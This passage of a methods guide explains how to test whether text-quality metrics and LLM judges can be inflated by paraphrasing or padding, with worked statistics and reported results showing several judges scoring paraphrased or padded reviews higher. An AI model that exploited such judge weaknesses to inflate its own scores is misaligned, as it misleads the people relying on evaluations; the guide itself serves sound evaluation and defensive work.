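The check needs both padded and cut pairs to show that a metric measures quality. A metric that scores a text and its padded version equally may simply be insensitive to quality, while one that scores a text above its cut version may only be counting words.

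In 2024, Xu and colleagues degraded reviews in three ways. For sentence deletion, they removed every second sentence from each section of a review and kept the headings. For deletion with completion, they marked each gap and asked GPT-4o to fill it with a sentence that doesn't "contribute significant information", which brought the review back to about its original length. For the third, they had Claude 3 Sonnet write a new review from the paper's abstract alone.

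Sentence deletion has the clearest justification. Anyone with the original review could make the shortened one without looking at the paper, so the shortened one can't contain more information about the paper than the original. The same is true of completion as long as the model adds only bland sentences, and completion also controls for length.

The GPT-4o judge's scores fell by 1.29 standard deviations after deletion but by only 0.42 after deletion with completion. The bland sentences used for completion were meant to add nothing, yet they recovered about two thirds of the loss. The judge may have scored the reviews higher for their length, but deletion also leaves a review disjointed, and smoother text deserves a somewhat higher score.

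The judge's scores rose by 0.72 when human reviews were replaced with reviews that a language model wrote from the abstract alone. This may be a serious failure, since a reviewer who has seen only the abstract can't check the proofs or the experiments, or it may be an effect of the change of author and the model's prompt, which required at least four reasons to accept the paper and four to reject it. Having the same model write one review from the abstract and another from the full paper would separate these explanations.

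The 2026 study has a similar problem with answers to questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the degraded version from limited context, such as the question alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores for medical answers rose by 1.18. Xu and colleagues count this as a failure of the judge, but a capable model may not have needed the missing context to write a better answer than the original. Unlike deleting sentences, writing a new text doesn't guarantee a worse one.

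Another degradation replaces the candidate with a text written for a different task, such as a review of another paper. The replacements come from the same pool as the originals, so on average they are as long and as well written. If a metric depends only on style, its average score should not change. A drop in the average score means that the metric also depends on whether the text fits the task. In the 2026 study, GPT-4o mini as a judge did not score the mismatched reviews significantly lower in two of the three peer-review datasets.

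A metric's shift after paraphrase should be compared with its shift after a real loss of content. In the 2024 results, the recall version of BARTScore fell by 0.03 standard deviations after each paraphrase but by only 0.02 when half the sentences were missing, so 0.03 is not a small shift for this metric. Much of the spread in its scores probably comes from the references, since a long or unusual reference is improbable whatever the candidate contains, and a wide spread makes any shift look small in standard deviations.

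Tests that degrade the text show only that a score can fall. If most scores are already near the top of the scale, a metric can pass every one of these tests and still have no room to score padded text higher. One remedy is to add an edit that improves the text, such as an explanation of why a flaw matters, and to confirm that the score rises.

### Scoring the same text twice

An LLM judge can give the same text different scores when it is run again with the same instructions. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured this with five identical runs on 100 samples per model. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, almost to zero. The judgments were identical 89.8% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.89. At a temperature of 0.7, kappa dropped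 to 0.39.

A check should score the unedited texts at least twice, with the settings the judge will have in actual use, to measure how much the judge's scores vary between runs. Metrics such as BLEU need no repeats because the same input always gives the same score. The original and edited versions of a text need separate calls so that the judge can't compare them. Scoring both in the same period protects against the provider changing the model in between.

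Repeated scoring also has a role in a different test, which rewords the judge's instructions and leaves the text alone. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, ran it on 25 judges with 880 items. For example, one instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and another whether it was "accurate". Each judge saw each item four times, twice with each instruction. The main result is a difference between two rates of agreement:

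$$\Delta\text{JSS} = \text{JSS}_{\text{para}} - \text{JSS}_{\text{rep}},$$

where JSS_para is how often the judge gave the same answer to the two wordings, and JSS_rep is how often it gave the same answer to identical wording. Rewording cost 18 percentage points of agreement when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, and between 3 and 6 points on three tasks with two possible answers.

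A judge can give the same answers when its instructions are reworded but change them when filler is added to the text, or the reverse. A paraphrase and padding check should therefore keep the instructions fixed, or be repeated in full with several wordings of them.

The JudgeSense score doesn't use the correct answers, so a judge that is always wrong in the same way gets a perfect score, like the metric that always gives a 5. An earlier version of the benchmark, since withdrawn, always put the correct answer first when judges chose between two, so a judge that always picked the first answer looked both accurate and stable. The new version shows each pair in both orders, which any check with a pairwise judge should do.

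Noise can also hide an effect. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through agent software instead of calling it directly, its self-agreement on coherence dropped from 0.998 to 0.684. The apparent loss of agreement from rewording shrank from 0.206 to 0.124, because a judge that is already inconsistent has less agreement to lose. They do not interpret results where self-agreement is below 0.90. Noise distorts average score shifts less, since random noise should push scores up about as often as down, but it still makes small shifts harder to detect.

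### A ready-made tool

The Judge Reliability Harness, the open-source library by Dev and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, automates much of this work for LLM judges. It converts a benchmark to a common format, generates and validates edited items, runs the judge on them and summarizes the results. The main tests are these:

| Test | What the software does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Label flip | Rewrites a response so that it clearly breaks the rubric or reverses the correct label | Decision changes |
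| Format (three tests) | Changes blank lines, spaces within lines or indentation | Same score |
| Paraphrase | Changes wording and sentence structure | Same score |
| Verbosity (two tests) | Writes a longer or a shorter version | Same score |
| Repeat scoring | Submits exact duplicates | Same score |
| Score levels | Writes new responses for each level of the scale | The intended level |

For records of AI agents at work, one model plans the changes and another makes them step by step, so that the agent in the edited record either breaks or satisfies the rubric. The label flips and score levels serve the same purpose as degradations, because a judge that always gave the same answer would fail these tests.

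A second model can check that a new item has its intended label or score. People can then review each item on a screen that shows the original beside the edited version. This step is optional, but the doubtful edits described earlier are a good reason to use it. A small study with eight tests on ten texts takes only 80 calls to a model.

The tool reports how often the judge's score matches the expected one. This suits yes-or-no labels, but it discards the direction and size of a shift. On a six-point scale, a judge that raises the score of every padded essay by one point gets the same result as one that lowers it by three. Where the expected score is the benchmark's own label, a judge that misgrades the original essay will fail the paraphrase test even if its score doesn't change. In the published results for essays, the judges matched the expected score less often on exact duplicates than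 on paraphrases, so paraphrasing can't have caused all the failures. Anyone using the tool to test a quality metric should also save the raw scores before and after each edit.

### Failures that look like results

Some errors produce a plausible number instead of an error message. One is the silent fallback in the 2026 experiments, where the original text replaced an edit after four failed attempts. If this happens for a fraction *q* of the texts, and those texts are otherwise typical, then

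$$\text{measured shift} = (1 - q) \times \text{true shift}.$$

If a fifth of the edits are missing and the unedited texts are still counted, a true rise of 0.25 appears as 0.20. This makes a metric look more resistant to padding and less sensitive to degradations than it is. The missing edits may also be atypical, since edits are more likely to fail on long texts and sensitive subjects.

A token limit can cut off the end of a long paraphrase, which turns it into a degradation. Both studies by Xu and colleagues limited model outputs to 4,000 tokens. The paraphrasing model may also refuse the request, or begin with "Here is the improved review", which the judge then scores as part of the text. The program that flags unchanged texts can catch most of these cases by also checking for an unexpected length or a stock opening phrase.

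One judge in JudgeSense declined about a quarter of the items in a task built on medical literature, while another declined none. Bellibatlu and colleagues record refusals separately from answers that their software can't read, because a refusal contains no judgment. Scoring either as zero would create a large and meaningless shift. Their software also follows a rule worth copying, which is to count a check as failed if it can't read the data it is supposed to inspect.

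Errors can enter as late as the results table. In the 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues, one of the ten metrics has exactly the same shifts and confidence intervals for the three degradations as for the two paraphrases and the padding, probably because someone copied a row.

### What to report

A report of the check should state:

- the construct, and the predicted direction of the score for each edit
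- where the texts came from, how many there were, and how their original scores were spread over the scale
- the paraphrasing models and their prompts, and the wording, amount and position of the filler
- who or what verified the edits, and how many needed repair or removal
- the metric's version and settings, including an LLM judge's full instructions
- the number of failed edits, refusals and unreadable scores, and how the analysis treated them
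- the variation between repeated scores of the same unedited text
- the score shift for every edit, including the degradations, with its uncertainty

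## How can a real score shift be told from noise?

The average score of 300 edited texts will almost never exactly equal the average of the originals. Some of the difference may come from the edit, and some from the choice of texts or randomness in the metric. A statistical test compares the average shift with the size of shift that chance usually produces.

### Each text as its own control

Suppose an LLM judge scores 300 reviews, each of a different paper, on a scale from 0 to 10, then scores the same reviews again after padding is added. Both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. The original and padded scores correlate at *r* = 0.9, and the average score rises by 0.15 points.

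A crude test treats the 300 original and 300 padded reviews as unrelated samples. The standard error, which is the typical amount by which chance moves the difference between the two averages, is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.5^2}{300} + \frac{1.5^2}{300}} = 0.122.$$

Dividing the shift by its standard error gives *t* = 0.15/0.122 = 1.2. If padding had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would still occur about 22% of the time. That probability is the p-value, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

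But most of the spread in the scores comes from differences between good and bad reviews, and these are the same before and after padding. Subtracting each review's original score from its new one removes them. If *σ* and *σ′* are the standard deviations before and after the edit, the shifts have the variance

$$\sigma_D^2 = \sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 - 2r\sigma\sigma' = 2.25 + 2.25 - 4.05 = 0.45.$$

The standard deviation of the shifts is therefore 0.67, less than half that of the scores. The standard error falls to 0.67/√300 = 0.039, and *t* rises to 3.9. Chance alone would produce a shift this large about once in 8,000 tries. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true shifts that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.07 to 0.23.

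This is the paired t-test. Its precision comes from the correlation, so with *r* = 0 it would do no better than the crude test. Replacing each candidate with a text about a different task brings *r* close to 0, because little of the original remains. The 2026 tests by Xu and colleagues used about 200 texts each. Their intervals for this replacement were mostly about ±0.20 standard deviations, which is what two unrelated samples of that size would give. Many of the intervals for padding were less than half as wide.

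### Two ways to standardize a shift

The SMD divides the average shift by the pooled standard deviation of the scores, which gives 0.15/1.5 = 0.10 in the example. Some researchers divide by the standard deviation of the shifts instead, which gives 0.15/0.67 = 0.22. When the scores have the same spread before and after the edit, the two are related by

$$d_{\text{paired}} = \frac{d_{\text{pooled}}}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}.$$

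The pooled version compares the shift with the differences between texts, so it shows how far the edit could move a text up a ranking. The paired version measures how consistent the shift is from one text to the next. For the same 0.15-point rise, they can be far apart:

| Correlation before and after | Pooled SMD | Paired SMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

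Someone who compared the paired SMD for one metric with the pooled SMD for another could conclude that padding inflates the first seven times as much, even though it moves texts up both rankings equally. Even a table with only paired SMDs would make the steadiest metrics look the easiest to inflate. The paired SMD is useful for planning, because *t* is the paired SMD times √*n*. Both studies by Xu and colleagues report the pooled SMD, which is better for comparing metrics.

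The pooled SMD still depends on which texts are in the sample. If all the reviews were of similar quality and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, the same 0.15-point shift would give an SMD of 0.30. The shift in points is therefore worth reporting as well.

### What a shift does to a comparison

A probability is easier to interpret than an SMD. Take one padded and one unpadded review at random from the same pool, so that neither is better on average. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the two texts are independent, the difference between their scores has a mean of *dσ* and a standard deviation of √2 *σ*. The padded review therefore wins with probability

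$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function and *d* the pooled SMD. An SMD of 0.10 gives 53% and one of 0.25 gives 57%, while a metric that ignored the padding would give 50%.

These figures are for texts that vary in quality. Two reviews that deserve the same score will usually get closer scores than two random ones, so padding one of them more often changes which scores higher. If the scores of equally deserving reviews had a standard deviation of 0.5, the padded one would score higher 58% of the time instead of 53%.

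The effect on a leaderboard is much larger, because a leaderboard compares averages. Suppose two equally good systems each write 300 reviews and one of them pads every review. The difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.122, as in the crude test above, so the padding system scores higher with probability Φ(0.15/0.122), or 89%. An SMD of 0.2 is small by a common rule of thumb, but even half of that would determine the ranking in most close comparisons between systems.

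### A significant shift can be tiny

Xu and colleagues (2024) counted a metric as failing if its average score rose significantly after a paraphrase or padding. Padding raised the recall version of BARTScore by a standardized mean difference of 0.004, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.005. The rise is significant because the interval excludes zero, but a padded review would outscore a random unpadded one only 50.1% of the time.

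The interval is so narrow because the metric is extremely steady. When the spread of the scores stays the same, the standard error of the pooled SMD is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1-r)}{n}}.$$

With 300 reviews, an interval this narrow implies a correlation above 0.9999 between the scores before and after padding. With a correlation that high, almost any shift is statistically significant, however small.

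The shift may still matter, because it is about a quarter of the metric's drop when a text loses half its sentences. Also, if a leaderboard scores every system against the same references, any spread that comes from the references would cancel out, so an SMD of 0.004 could affect the ranking.

### No significant increase is weak evidence of robustness

In the 2026 study, a metric passes a manipulation test when its score doesn't rise significantly, so a noisy metric can pass more easily. The table shows how padding changed three metrics' scores on one set of peer-grading reports. All three metrics estimate mutual information, which is how much knowing the candidate reduces uncertainty about the reference.

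| Metric | Average shift (SMD) | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | +0.06 | +0.01 to +0.11 | Fails |
| TVD-MI, whole texts | +0.05 | −0.09 to +0.19 | Passes |
| TVD-MI, single statements | +0.05 | −0.01 to +0.11 | Passes |

The estimated shifts are practically the same. GEM fails because its scores are steady enough for a small rise to be detected. The whole-text version of TVD-MI passes with an interval almost three times as wide, which includes rises much larger than any in GEM's interval. With about 200 texts, that width implies a correlation of only about 0.5 between a text's scores before and after padding, even though the padding adds the same sentences to every text.

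Xu and colleagues acknowledge that randomness in their metrics can obscure the robustness tests, and suggest repeating the language-model calls. Under the current rule, a developer could help a metric pass by adding random numbers to its scores.

### Power, or how many texts a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a shift of a given size if the shift exists. With 300 reviews, the worked example has 97% power to detect a true shift of 0.15 points. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%, which requires about

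$$n \approx \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{2.80 \times 0.67}{0.15}\right)^2 \approx 157$$

texts, where *δ* is the shift to be detected. The 1.96 comes from the significance level of 0.05 and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the shift quadruples the number of texts.

Most of the tests by Dev and colleagues used only ten texts. With ten texts and the same spread of shifts, the standard error would be 0.21, and the test's power, or chance of detecting a true shift, would be about 10% for a shift of 0.15 points. The true shift would have to be about 0.67 points for the test to have 80% power.

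Ten texts are also too few to estimate how often a judge's score matches the expected one. In one of the formatting tests, one judge matched the expected score on all ten texts. A judge that failed on 26% of all texts would still have a 5% chance of matching all ten, so the result can't rule out a failure rate of one in four.

Samples this small may explain why the four judges matched the expected score on 60% of paraphrases of the school essays but on only 37.5% of exact repeats. If a single judge matches the expected score six times out of ten, the 95% interval for its match rate runs from about 31% to 83%. Averaging four judges reduces this uncertainty less than it seems to, because all four graded the same essays.

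*Judging the Judges* used 400 pairs of answers to test whether better prompts bring a judge closer to human preferences. According to its power calculation, the smallest improvement the test could detect was about 4 to 5 percentage points. The paper describes smaller, nonsignificant differences as a lack of evidence for an effect at that sample size, and warns against concluding from them that there is no effect.

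In their study of reworded instructions, Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated a minimum detectable effect for each judge on each task, equal to 2.80 times the standard error. In 87 results, the judge agreed with itself often enough for the result to be worth interpreting, but 36 of these were smaller than the minimum for that judge and task. The researchers call these 36 uninformative rather than null.

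This warning is useful, but the label is too broad. The confidence interval is more informative than the comparison with the minimum. In the worked example, the minimum is 0.11 points. An estimate of 0.09 would be below it but still significant (*t* = 2.3). An estimate of zero would also be below it, but its confidence interval would rule out any shift larger than 0.08.

### Showing that a shift is small enough

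Showing that a metric resists padding requires a test that can fail for lack of evidence. In an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses a margin Δ, the largest shift that would be harmless. Two one-sided tests then check whether the true shift is above −Δ and below +Δ, and the metric passes only if both succeed. With a margin of 0.3 points, the worked example gives

$$t_{\text{lower}} = \frac{0.15 + 0.3}{0.039} = 11.6, \qquad t_{\text{upper}} = \frac{0.3 - 0.15}{0.039} = 3.9.$$

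Both are well above 1.65, the threshold for a one-sided test at 0.05. Another way to run the same test is to check whether the 90% confidence interval, here 0.09 to 0.21, lies entirely inside the margin.

The shift is thus both significantly above zero and equivalent to zero. There is no contradiction, because padding does raise the score and the rise is smaller than 0.3 points. The table gives the four possible combinations, with the same spread of shifts throughout:

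| Average shift | Texts | 95% interval | Differs from zero? | Equivalent within 0.3? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.15 | 300 | 0.07 to 0.23 | Yes | Yes | A real but small rise |
| +0.50 | 300 | 0.42 to 0.58 | Yes | No | A real and large rise |
| +0.02 | 300 | −0.06 to 0.10 | No | Yes | No rise that matters |
| +0.15 | 10 | −0.33 to 0.63 | No | No | Too few texts to tell |

If only significant increases counted as failures, the last two rows would pass and the first would fail. With ten texts, the 90% interval extends 0.39 points on either side of the estimate, so even an average shift of zero couldn't show equivalence within 0.3 points.

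An equivalence test also changes the results for the padded peer-grading reports. With a margin of 0.15 standard deviations, GEM passes because its 90% interval ends at about 0.10, but the whole-text version of TVD-MI fails because its interval extends to about 0.17.

The conclusion depends on the margin, and the right margin depends on how the metric is used. On a leaderboard, the margin should be small compared with the usual gap between neighboring systems. A margin of 0.3 points is only a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores, but a system that gained 0.3 points from padding would beat an equally good one 99% of the time on a leaderboard of 300 texts. The same margin might suit a tool that flags weak reviews for a second reading.

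Stricter margins require more texts. If the true shift is zero, showing equivalence within 0.3 points with 80% power takes about 45 texts, and showing it within 0.05 takes about 1,540. Researchers can also set the margin as a fraction of the drop in score after a real loss of content, such as a tenth of the drop after deleting half the sentences. Either way, they have to fix the margin before seeing the shifts, because almost any metric will pass if the margin is wide enough.

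A margin can also be used to show that a shift is too large to ignore. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether rewording the instructions reduced judges' agreement by more than 2 percentage points. They call this test "equivalence-style", but it checks whether the effect lies outside the margin, not inside it. The test found a loss of more than 2 points on two of the four tasks. On the other two, the estimated losses were 3.4 and 4.5 points, but the data couldn't establish that the loss was over 2 points, nor did they show that it was under 2.

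### One direction or two

A two-sided test checks for a shift in either direction, and a one-sided test only for a shift in the direction the researcher chose beforehand. The one-sided test detects small shifts in that direction more easily. If the average rise in the worked example were 0.07 points instead of 0.15, *t* would be 1.8. The one-sided p-value would be 0.036, which is significant, but the two-sided p-value would be 0.072, which isn't. Choosing between the tests after seeing the result doubles the chance of a false alarm.

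A one-sided test suits degradations, where the only acceptable result is a fall. It also suits padding when the only concern is whether writers can inflate their scores. For paraphrase it is usually a mistake, because a metric is faulty if a harmless change of wording moves its score in either direction. In 2024, BLEU fell by almost a full standard deviation after GPT-4o's paraphrases, and a test for increases alone would have missed the drop.

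### Coarse scores

LLM judges often give whole numbers, so many texts keep the same score. Suppose that in the worked example 93 reviews gained one point after padding, 48 lost one and 159 stayed the same. The average shift is (93 − 48)/300 = 0.15, and the standard deviation of the shifts is again 0.67. The t-test still works, because the average of 300 shifts is close to normally distributed even though the individual shifts aren't. With 20 or 30 texts, the test would be less reliable.

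A permutation test can help tell a real shift from noise. If padding has no effect, each review's scores with and without padding could just as easily have been swapped, which would reverse the sign of its shift. A program reverses the signs at random, say 10,000 times, and counts how often the average shift is at least as far from zero as the one observed.

Every nonzero shift here is one point up or down, so the permutation test is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each of the 141 reviews that changed. A split at least as uneven as 93 to 48 would come up about twice in 10,000 tries. The same calculation works for yes-or-no verdicts, where statisticians call it McNemar's test. *Judging the Judges* used a common approximation to it. For one judge, a new prompt turned 45 wrong verdicts right and 27 right verdicts wrong, which gives a p-value of 0.045. The 328 verdicts that stayed right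 or stayed wrong don't affect the result.

Rank tests such as Wilcoxon's signed-rank test rank the shifts by size and use only the ranks, so one enormous shift can't dominate. But they can give a different result from the average. Suppose 200 texts gain a tenth of a point and 20 lose a whole point. The average shift is zero, but a rank test would still show a highly significant rise. If the scores go into an average, as on a leaderboard, a permutation test of the average shift is the better choice.

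### Texts that share a source

All of these tests assume that the shifts are independent. They often aren't, because datasets tend to contain several summaries of the same article or several reviews of the same paper. If filler happens to match some words of a reference, every candidate that shares this reference gains from it. When each source has *m* texts and the shifts within a source correlate at *c*, the true variance of the average is larger than the simple formula gives by a factor of

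$$1 + (m - 1)c.$$

Suppose the 300 texts in the worked example were summaries of 30 articles, ten per article, with a correlation of 0.2 between the shifts for the same article. The factor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The standard error rises from 0.039 to 0.065, and *t* falls from 3.9 to 2.3. The 300 summaries provide about as much information as 107 independent texts.

A cluster bootstrap gives a confidence interval without requiring an estimate of the correlation. It draws 30 articles at random with replacement, keeps all ten summaries of each with their scores, and computes the average shift. After 2,000 or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages gives the confidence interval. If each text has three paraphrases, those are also kept together, since 900 paraphrases of 300 texts aren't 900 independent observations. The software by Bellibatlu and colleagues computes an interval only after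 the user specifies which rows belong together.

The same problem arises when a researcher generalizes across judges. The 25 judges that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested came from only eight developers, one of which supplied seven. Models from the same developer share training data and methods, so they may also share weaknesses. Treating the judges as independent would have shrunk the standard errors by a factor of 1.37 to 1.63, and all four tasks, rather than two, would have exceeded the 2-point threshold.

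### When the judge's own output varies

Part of the spread in the shifts comes from the judge's variation between runs. Suppose the differences between two runs on the unedited texts have a standard deviation of 0.6, and so a variance of 0.36. The shifts after padding have a total variance of 0.45, so only the remaining 0.09 reflects real differences in how padding affects each review.

Averaging *k* runs of each version reduces the judge's part of the variance to 0.36/*k*. With four runs, the standard error in the worked example falls from 0.039 to 0.024. The same number of calls would cover one run on 1,200 reviews, with a standard error of 0.019. New texts are therefore the better use of the calls, if they are available and don't all come from the same few sources.

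The judge's noise can also mislead anyone who wants to know which texts gain most. A review with a very low first score probably scored a little too low by chance, and on average it will do better the next time, with or without padding. With the figures above, a review that scored three points below average would gain about 0.24 points from a second run on the unchanged text.

This pattern makes padding look especially helpful to weak reviews. It could also make a biased paraphrase test look fair, since an edit that really improves clarity should help badly written reviews most. Grouping the reviews by something other than the score used to calculate the shift, such as human grades or a separate run of the judge, avoids the problem.

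### Many tests at once

A check with several metrics, edits and datasets soon involves dozens of tests. If a metric is perfectly invariant and each of 30 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} = 0.79.$$

In 2026, Xu and colleagues ran 30 manipulation tests at this 0.05 level. The tests weren't independent, because different edits used the same texts, so the 79% chance of at least one false alarm is only a rough guide. Chance alone would produce an average of 1.5 false alarms whether or not the tests were independent. One or two failures out of 30 are therefore weak evidence of a real shift, but chance can't explain the LLM judges' 18 to 26 failures.

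The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, *m*. Holm's correction also limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, whether or not the tests are independent, and it finds more real effects. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on. At the first p-value that is too large, it stops and rejects nothing further.

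*Judging the Judges* compared four prompting methods with a plain prompt on five judges, which makes 20 tests. Five were significant before correction:

| Judge and method | p-value | Holm's threshold | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, combined method | < 0.0001 | 0.05/20 = 0.0025 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, combined method | < 0.0001 | 0.05/19 = 0.0026 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, step-by-step reasoning | 0.0009 | 0.05/18 = 0.0028 | Yes |
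| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both answer orders | 0.004 | 0.05/17 = 0.0029 | No |
| Llama 3.3, combined method | 0.011 | 0.05/16 = 0.0031 | No |

These p-values come from a regression. McNemar's test on the same data gives p = 0.004 for the third row, which leaves only two results that pass the significance threshold. The paper reports three passing results in some places and two in others, which shows how much a borderline result can depend on the choice of test.

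The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among significant results, which suits exploratory work where a few false alarms are tolerable. Bellibatlu and colleagues used it with a 10% limit for individual judges and used Holm's method for their four main claims. They had fixed their outcome measure before the full run but added the correction plan about 70 minutes after committing the first judge's complete results. They disclose this and don't describe the plan as preregistered.

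Corrections for multiple tests make it harder to find a significant increase. If a metric passes when no increase is significant, corrections make passing easier, and a researcher who wants to show robustness could get almost any metric to pass by adding enough tests. Equivalence tests don't have this weakness. To claim that a metric stays within the margin on all 30 tests, a researcher can run each test at the 0.05 level without correction, because the metric must pass every test for the claim to hold.

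Requiring a metric to pass every test reduces statistical power. If each of 30 independent tests had a 90% chance of confirming equivalence for a robust metric, the metric would pass all of them only 4% of the time. Raising that to 80% would require more than 99% power in each test, and so considerably more texts.

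## What happens to scores when texts are paraphrased?

Paraphrasing changes the scores of most metrics, and the direction depends on how the metric works. Metrics that count shared words usually give paraphrased texts lower scores, LLM judges usually give them higher scores, and metrics based on probability or embeddings can do either. Xu and colleagues (2024) tested all of these kinds of metric on the same paraphrases. The table gives the SMDs with 95% intervals for the ICLR 2023 peer reviews and for 300 Yelp restaurant reviews.

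| Metric | Peer reviews, GPT-4o paraphrase | Peer reviews, Llama 3.1 paraphrase | Restaurant reviews, GPT-4o | Restaurant reviews, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.98 ± 0.05 | −0.92 ± 0.05 | +0.10 ± 0.09 | +0.05 ± 0.11 |
| ROUGE-L | +0.03 ± 0.02 | +0.12 ± 0.04 | +0.02 ± 0.06 | +0.08 ± 0.07 |
| BERTScore | +0.13 ± 0.02 | +0.06 ± 0.03 | −0.02 ± 0.02 | −0.10 ± 0.03 |
| BARTScore, precision | +0.22 ± 0.01 | +0.54 ± 0.05 | +0.37 ± 0.03 | +0.51 ± 0.06 |
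| GPT-4o as judge | +0.19 ± 0.03 | +0.10 ± 0.04 | +0.30 ± 0.06 | +0.45 ± 0.07 |

### Metrics that count shared words

BLEU's fall on paraphrased peer reviews is the largest shift in the table. At −0.98, a paraphrased review would outscore a randomly chosen original only about 25% of the time. Faithful paraphrasing lowered BLEU more than removing half the sentences (−0.28) or having a model write a new review from the paper's abstract alone (−0.69).

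BLEU usually takes the fractions of a candidate's one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that also appear in the reference, and combines the four fractions as a geometric mean. If a candidate repeats the reference sentence "The proof assumes independent noise, but the sensor data are correlated" with one or two words changed, every run that contains a changed word stops matching. ROUGE-L can skip the changed words because it looks for the longest sequence of shared words in the same order and allows gaps.

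| Change | 1-word runs | 2-word runs | 3-word runs | 4-word runs | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11/11 | 10/10 | 9/9 | 8/8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "data" becomes "readings" | 10/11 | 8/10 | 6/9 | 5/8 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| "but" also becomes "although" | 9/11 | 6/10 | 3/9 | 2/8 | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Replacing two words out of eleven cut the BLEU score by more than half. But a paraphrase can only break matches that exist, which probably explains why BLEU didn't fall on restaurant reviews, since two customers describing the same restaurant rarely use the same four words in a row. ICLR reviewers have more wording in common because they fill in a form with the same four headings and tend to share stock phrases such as "the paper is well written". A paraphrase that alters the headings or stock phrases loses matches that had little to do with the paper under review. Repeating the test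 without the headings would show how much of the fall in BLEU comes from them.

Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model paraphrase texts from seven datasets, using a prompt that also let it reorganize them. The last column shows how many of the four LLM judges gave significantly higher scores after the paraphrase.

| Dataset | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Judges with a significant rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer grading, set 1 | +0.47 | −0.02 | 4 |
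| Peer grading, set 2 | −1.97 | −0.18 | 4 |
| ICLR 2026 reviews | −0.98 | +0.09 | 4 |
| News summaries | −0.09 | +0.13 | 3 |
| Opinion summaries | −0.62 | −0.58 | 2 |
| Long answers to questions | −0.16 | +0.02 | 3 |
| Medical answers | −0.21 | −0.16 | 2 |

ROUGE-L hardly changed on the 2023 conference reviews but fell by almost one standard deviation on the 2026 ones. The looser prompt is a likely cause, since ROUGE-L only counts matching words that appear in the same order. If a paraphrase moves a paragraph to the top, ROUGE-L can no longer count all the matches in both that paragraph and the rest of the text. The review form and the references also differed between the two years, so the prompt may not explain the whole change.

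On the first peer-grading set, however, paraphrasing raised both scores, BLEU by 0.68. The student reports were probably shorter than their references. BLEU penalizes short candidates, so a paraphrase longer than the original can gain more from its length than it loses from its new wording. Filler also raised both scores on this set, which is consistent with this explanation.

On medical answers, ROUGE-L fell by only 0.21. Much of the overlap between two medical answers consists of drug and condition names, which a paraphraser has to leave unchanged. A wide spread of scores on medical answers would also make the SMD smaller. The size of the shift therefore depends on the dataset as well as the metric, so a word-counting metric can shift slightly on one dataset and very far on another.

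### Metrics based on probability and embeddings

The precision version of BARTScore measures how probable the candidate is, given the reference. Xu and colleagues ran it with Llama 3.1 8B in place of BART. A language model paraphrases a text into wording to which language models assign high probability, so paraphrasing should raise this score, and should raise it most when the paraphrasing model is related to the scoring model. Both Llama and GPT-4o paraphrases raised the score, and the Llama paraphrases raised it more on peer reviews (0.54 against 0.22) and on restaurant reviews (0.51 against 0.37).

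Length may account for some of this. The score seems to be the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, not their average. Each log-probability is zero or negative, so shorter texts tend to score higher, and deleting half the sentences raised the score by 0.63. If the Llama paraphrases were shorter, their length would also have raised their scores. Dividing each score by the number of tokens would help separate the effect of length from the other effects of paraphrasing.

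The score from the recall version, which reverses the roles of the two texts, fell slightly. The references were human reviews, and a model may predict them a little better from a candidate in human prose than from a polished rewrite.

BERTScore rose on the 2023 peer reviews, fell or stayed level on restaurant reviews, and changed by between −0.58 and +0.13 in 2026. It matches words by their meaning in context, so a synonym lowers it much less than it lowers BLEU. The remaining change seems to depend on style. A paraphrase in careful prose moves the candidate towards formal references and away from chatty ones. BERTScore's largest rise on the 2023 reviews, 0.84, came from replacing human reviews with ones a model wrote from the abstract, which would be hard to explain if BERTScore responded mainly to content.

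### LLM judges

In the 2026 study, paraphrase significantly raised the judge's score in 22 of 28 combinations of judge and dataset. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini gave higher scores on all seven datasets, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini each did so on four. All four judges gave higher scores on all three peer-review datasets.

Paraphrasing raised scores on the ICLR 2026 reviews by 0.25 ± 0.09 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.17 ± 0.10 for GPT-5 mini. On a leaderboard with 300 reviews per system, even the smaller increase would put a system that paraphrased its reviews ahead of an equally good one that didn't about 98% of the time.

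Paraphrasing the 2023 reviews raised their GPT-4o scores by 0.19, about a seventh as much as removing half the sentences lowered them. The table shows the same comparison for the first peer-grading set in 2026, and also includes the hedging and strengthening edits.

| Judge | Paraphrased | Hedged | Strengthened | Half the sentences deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.14 | +0.16 | +0.14 | −0.39 |
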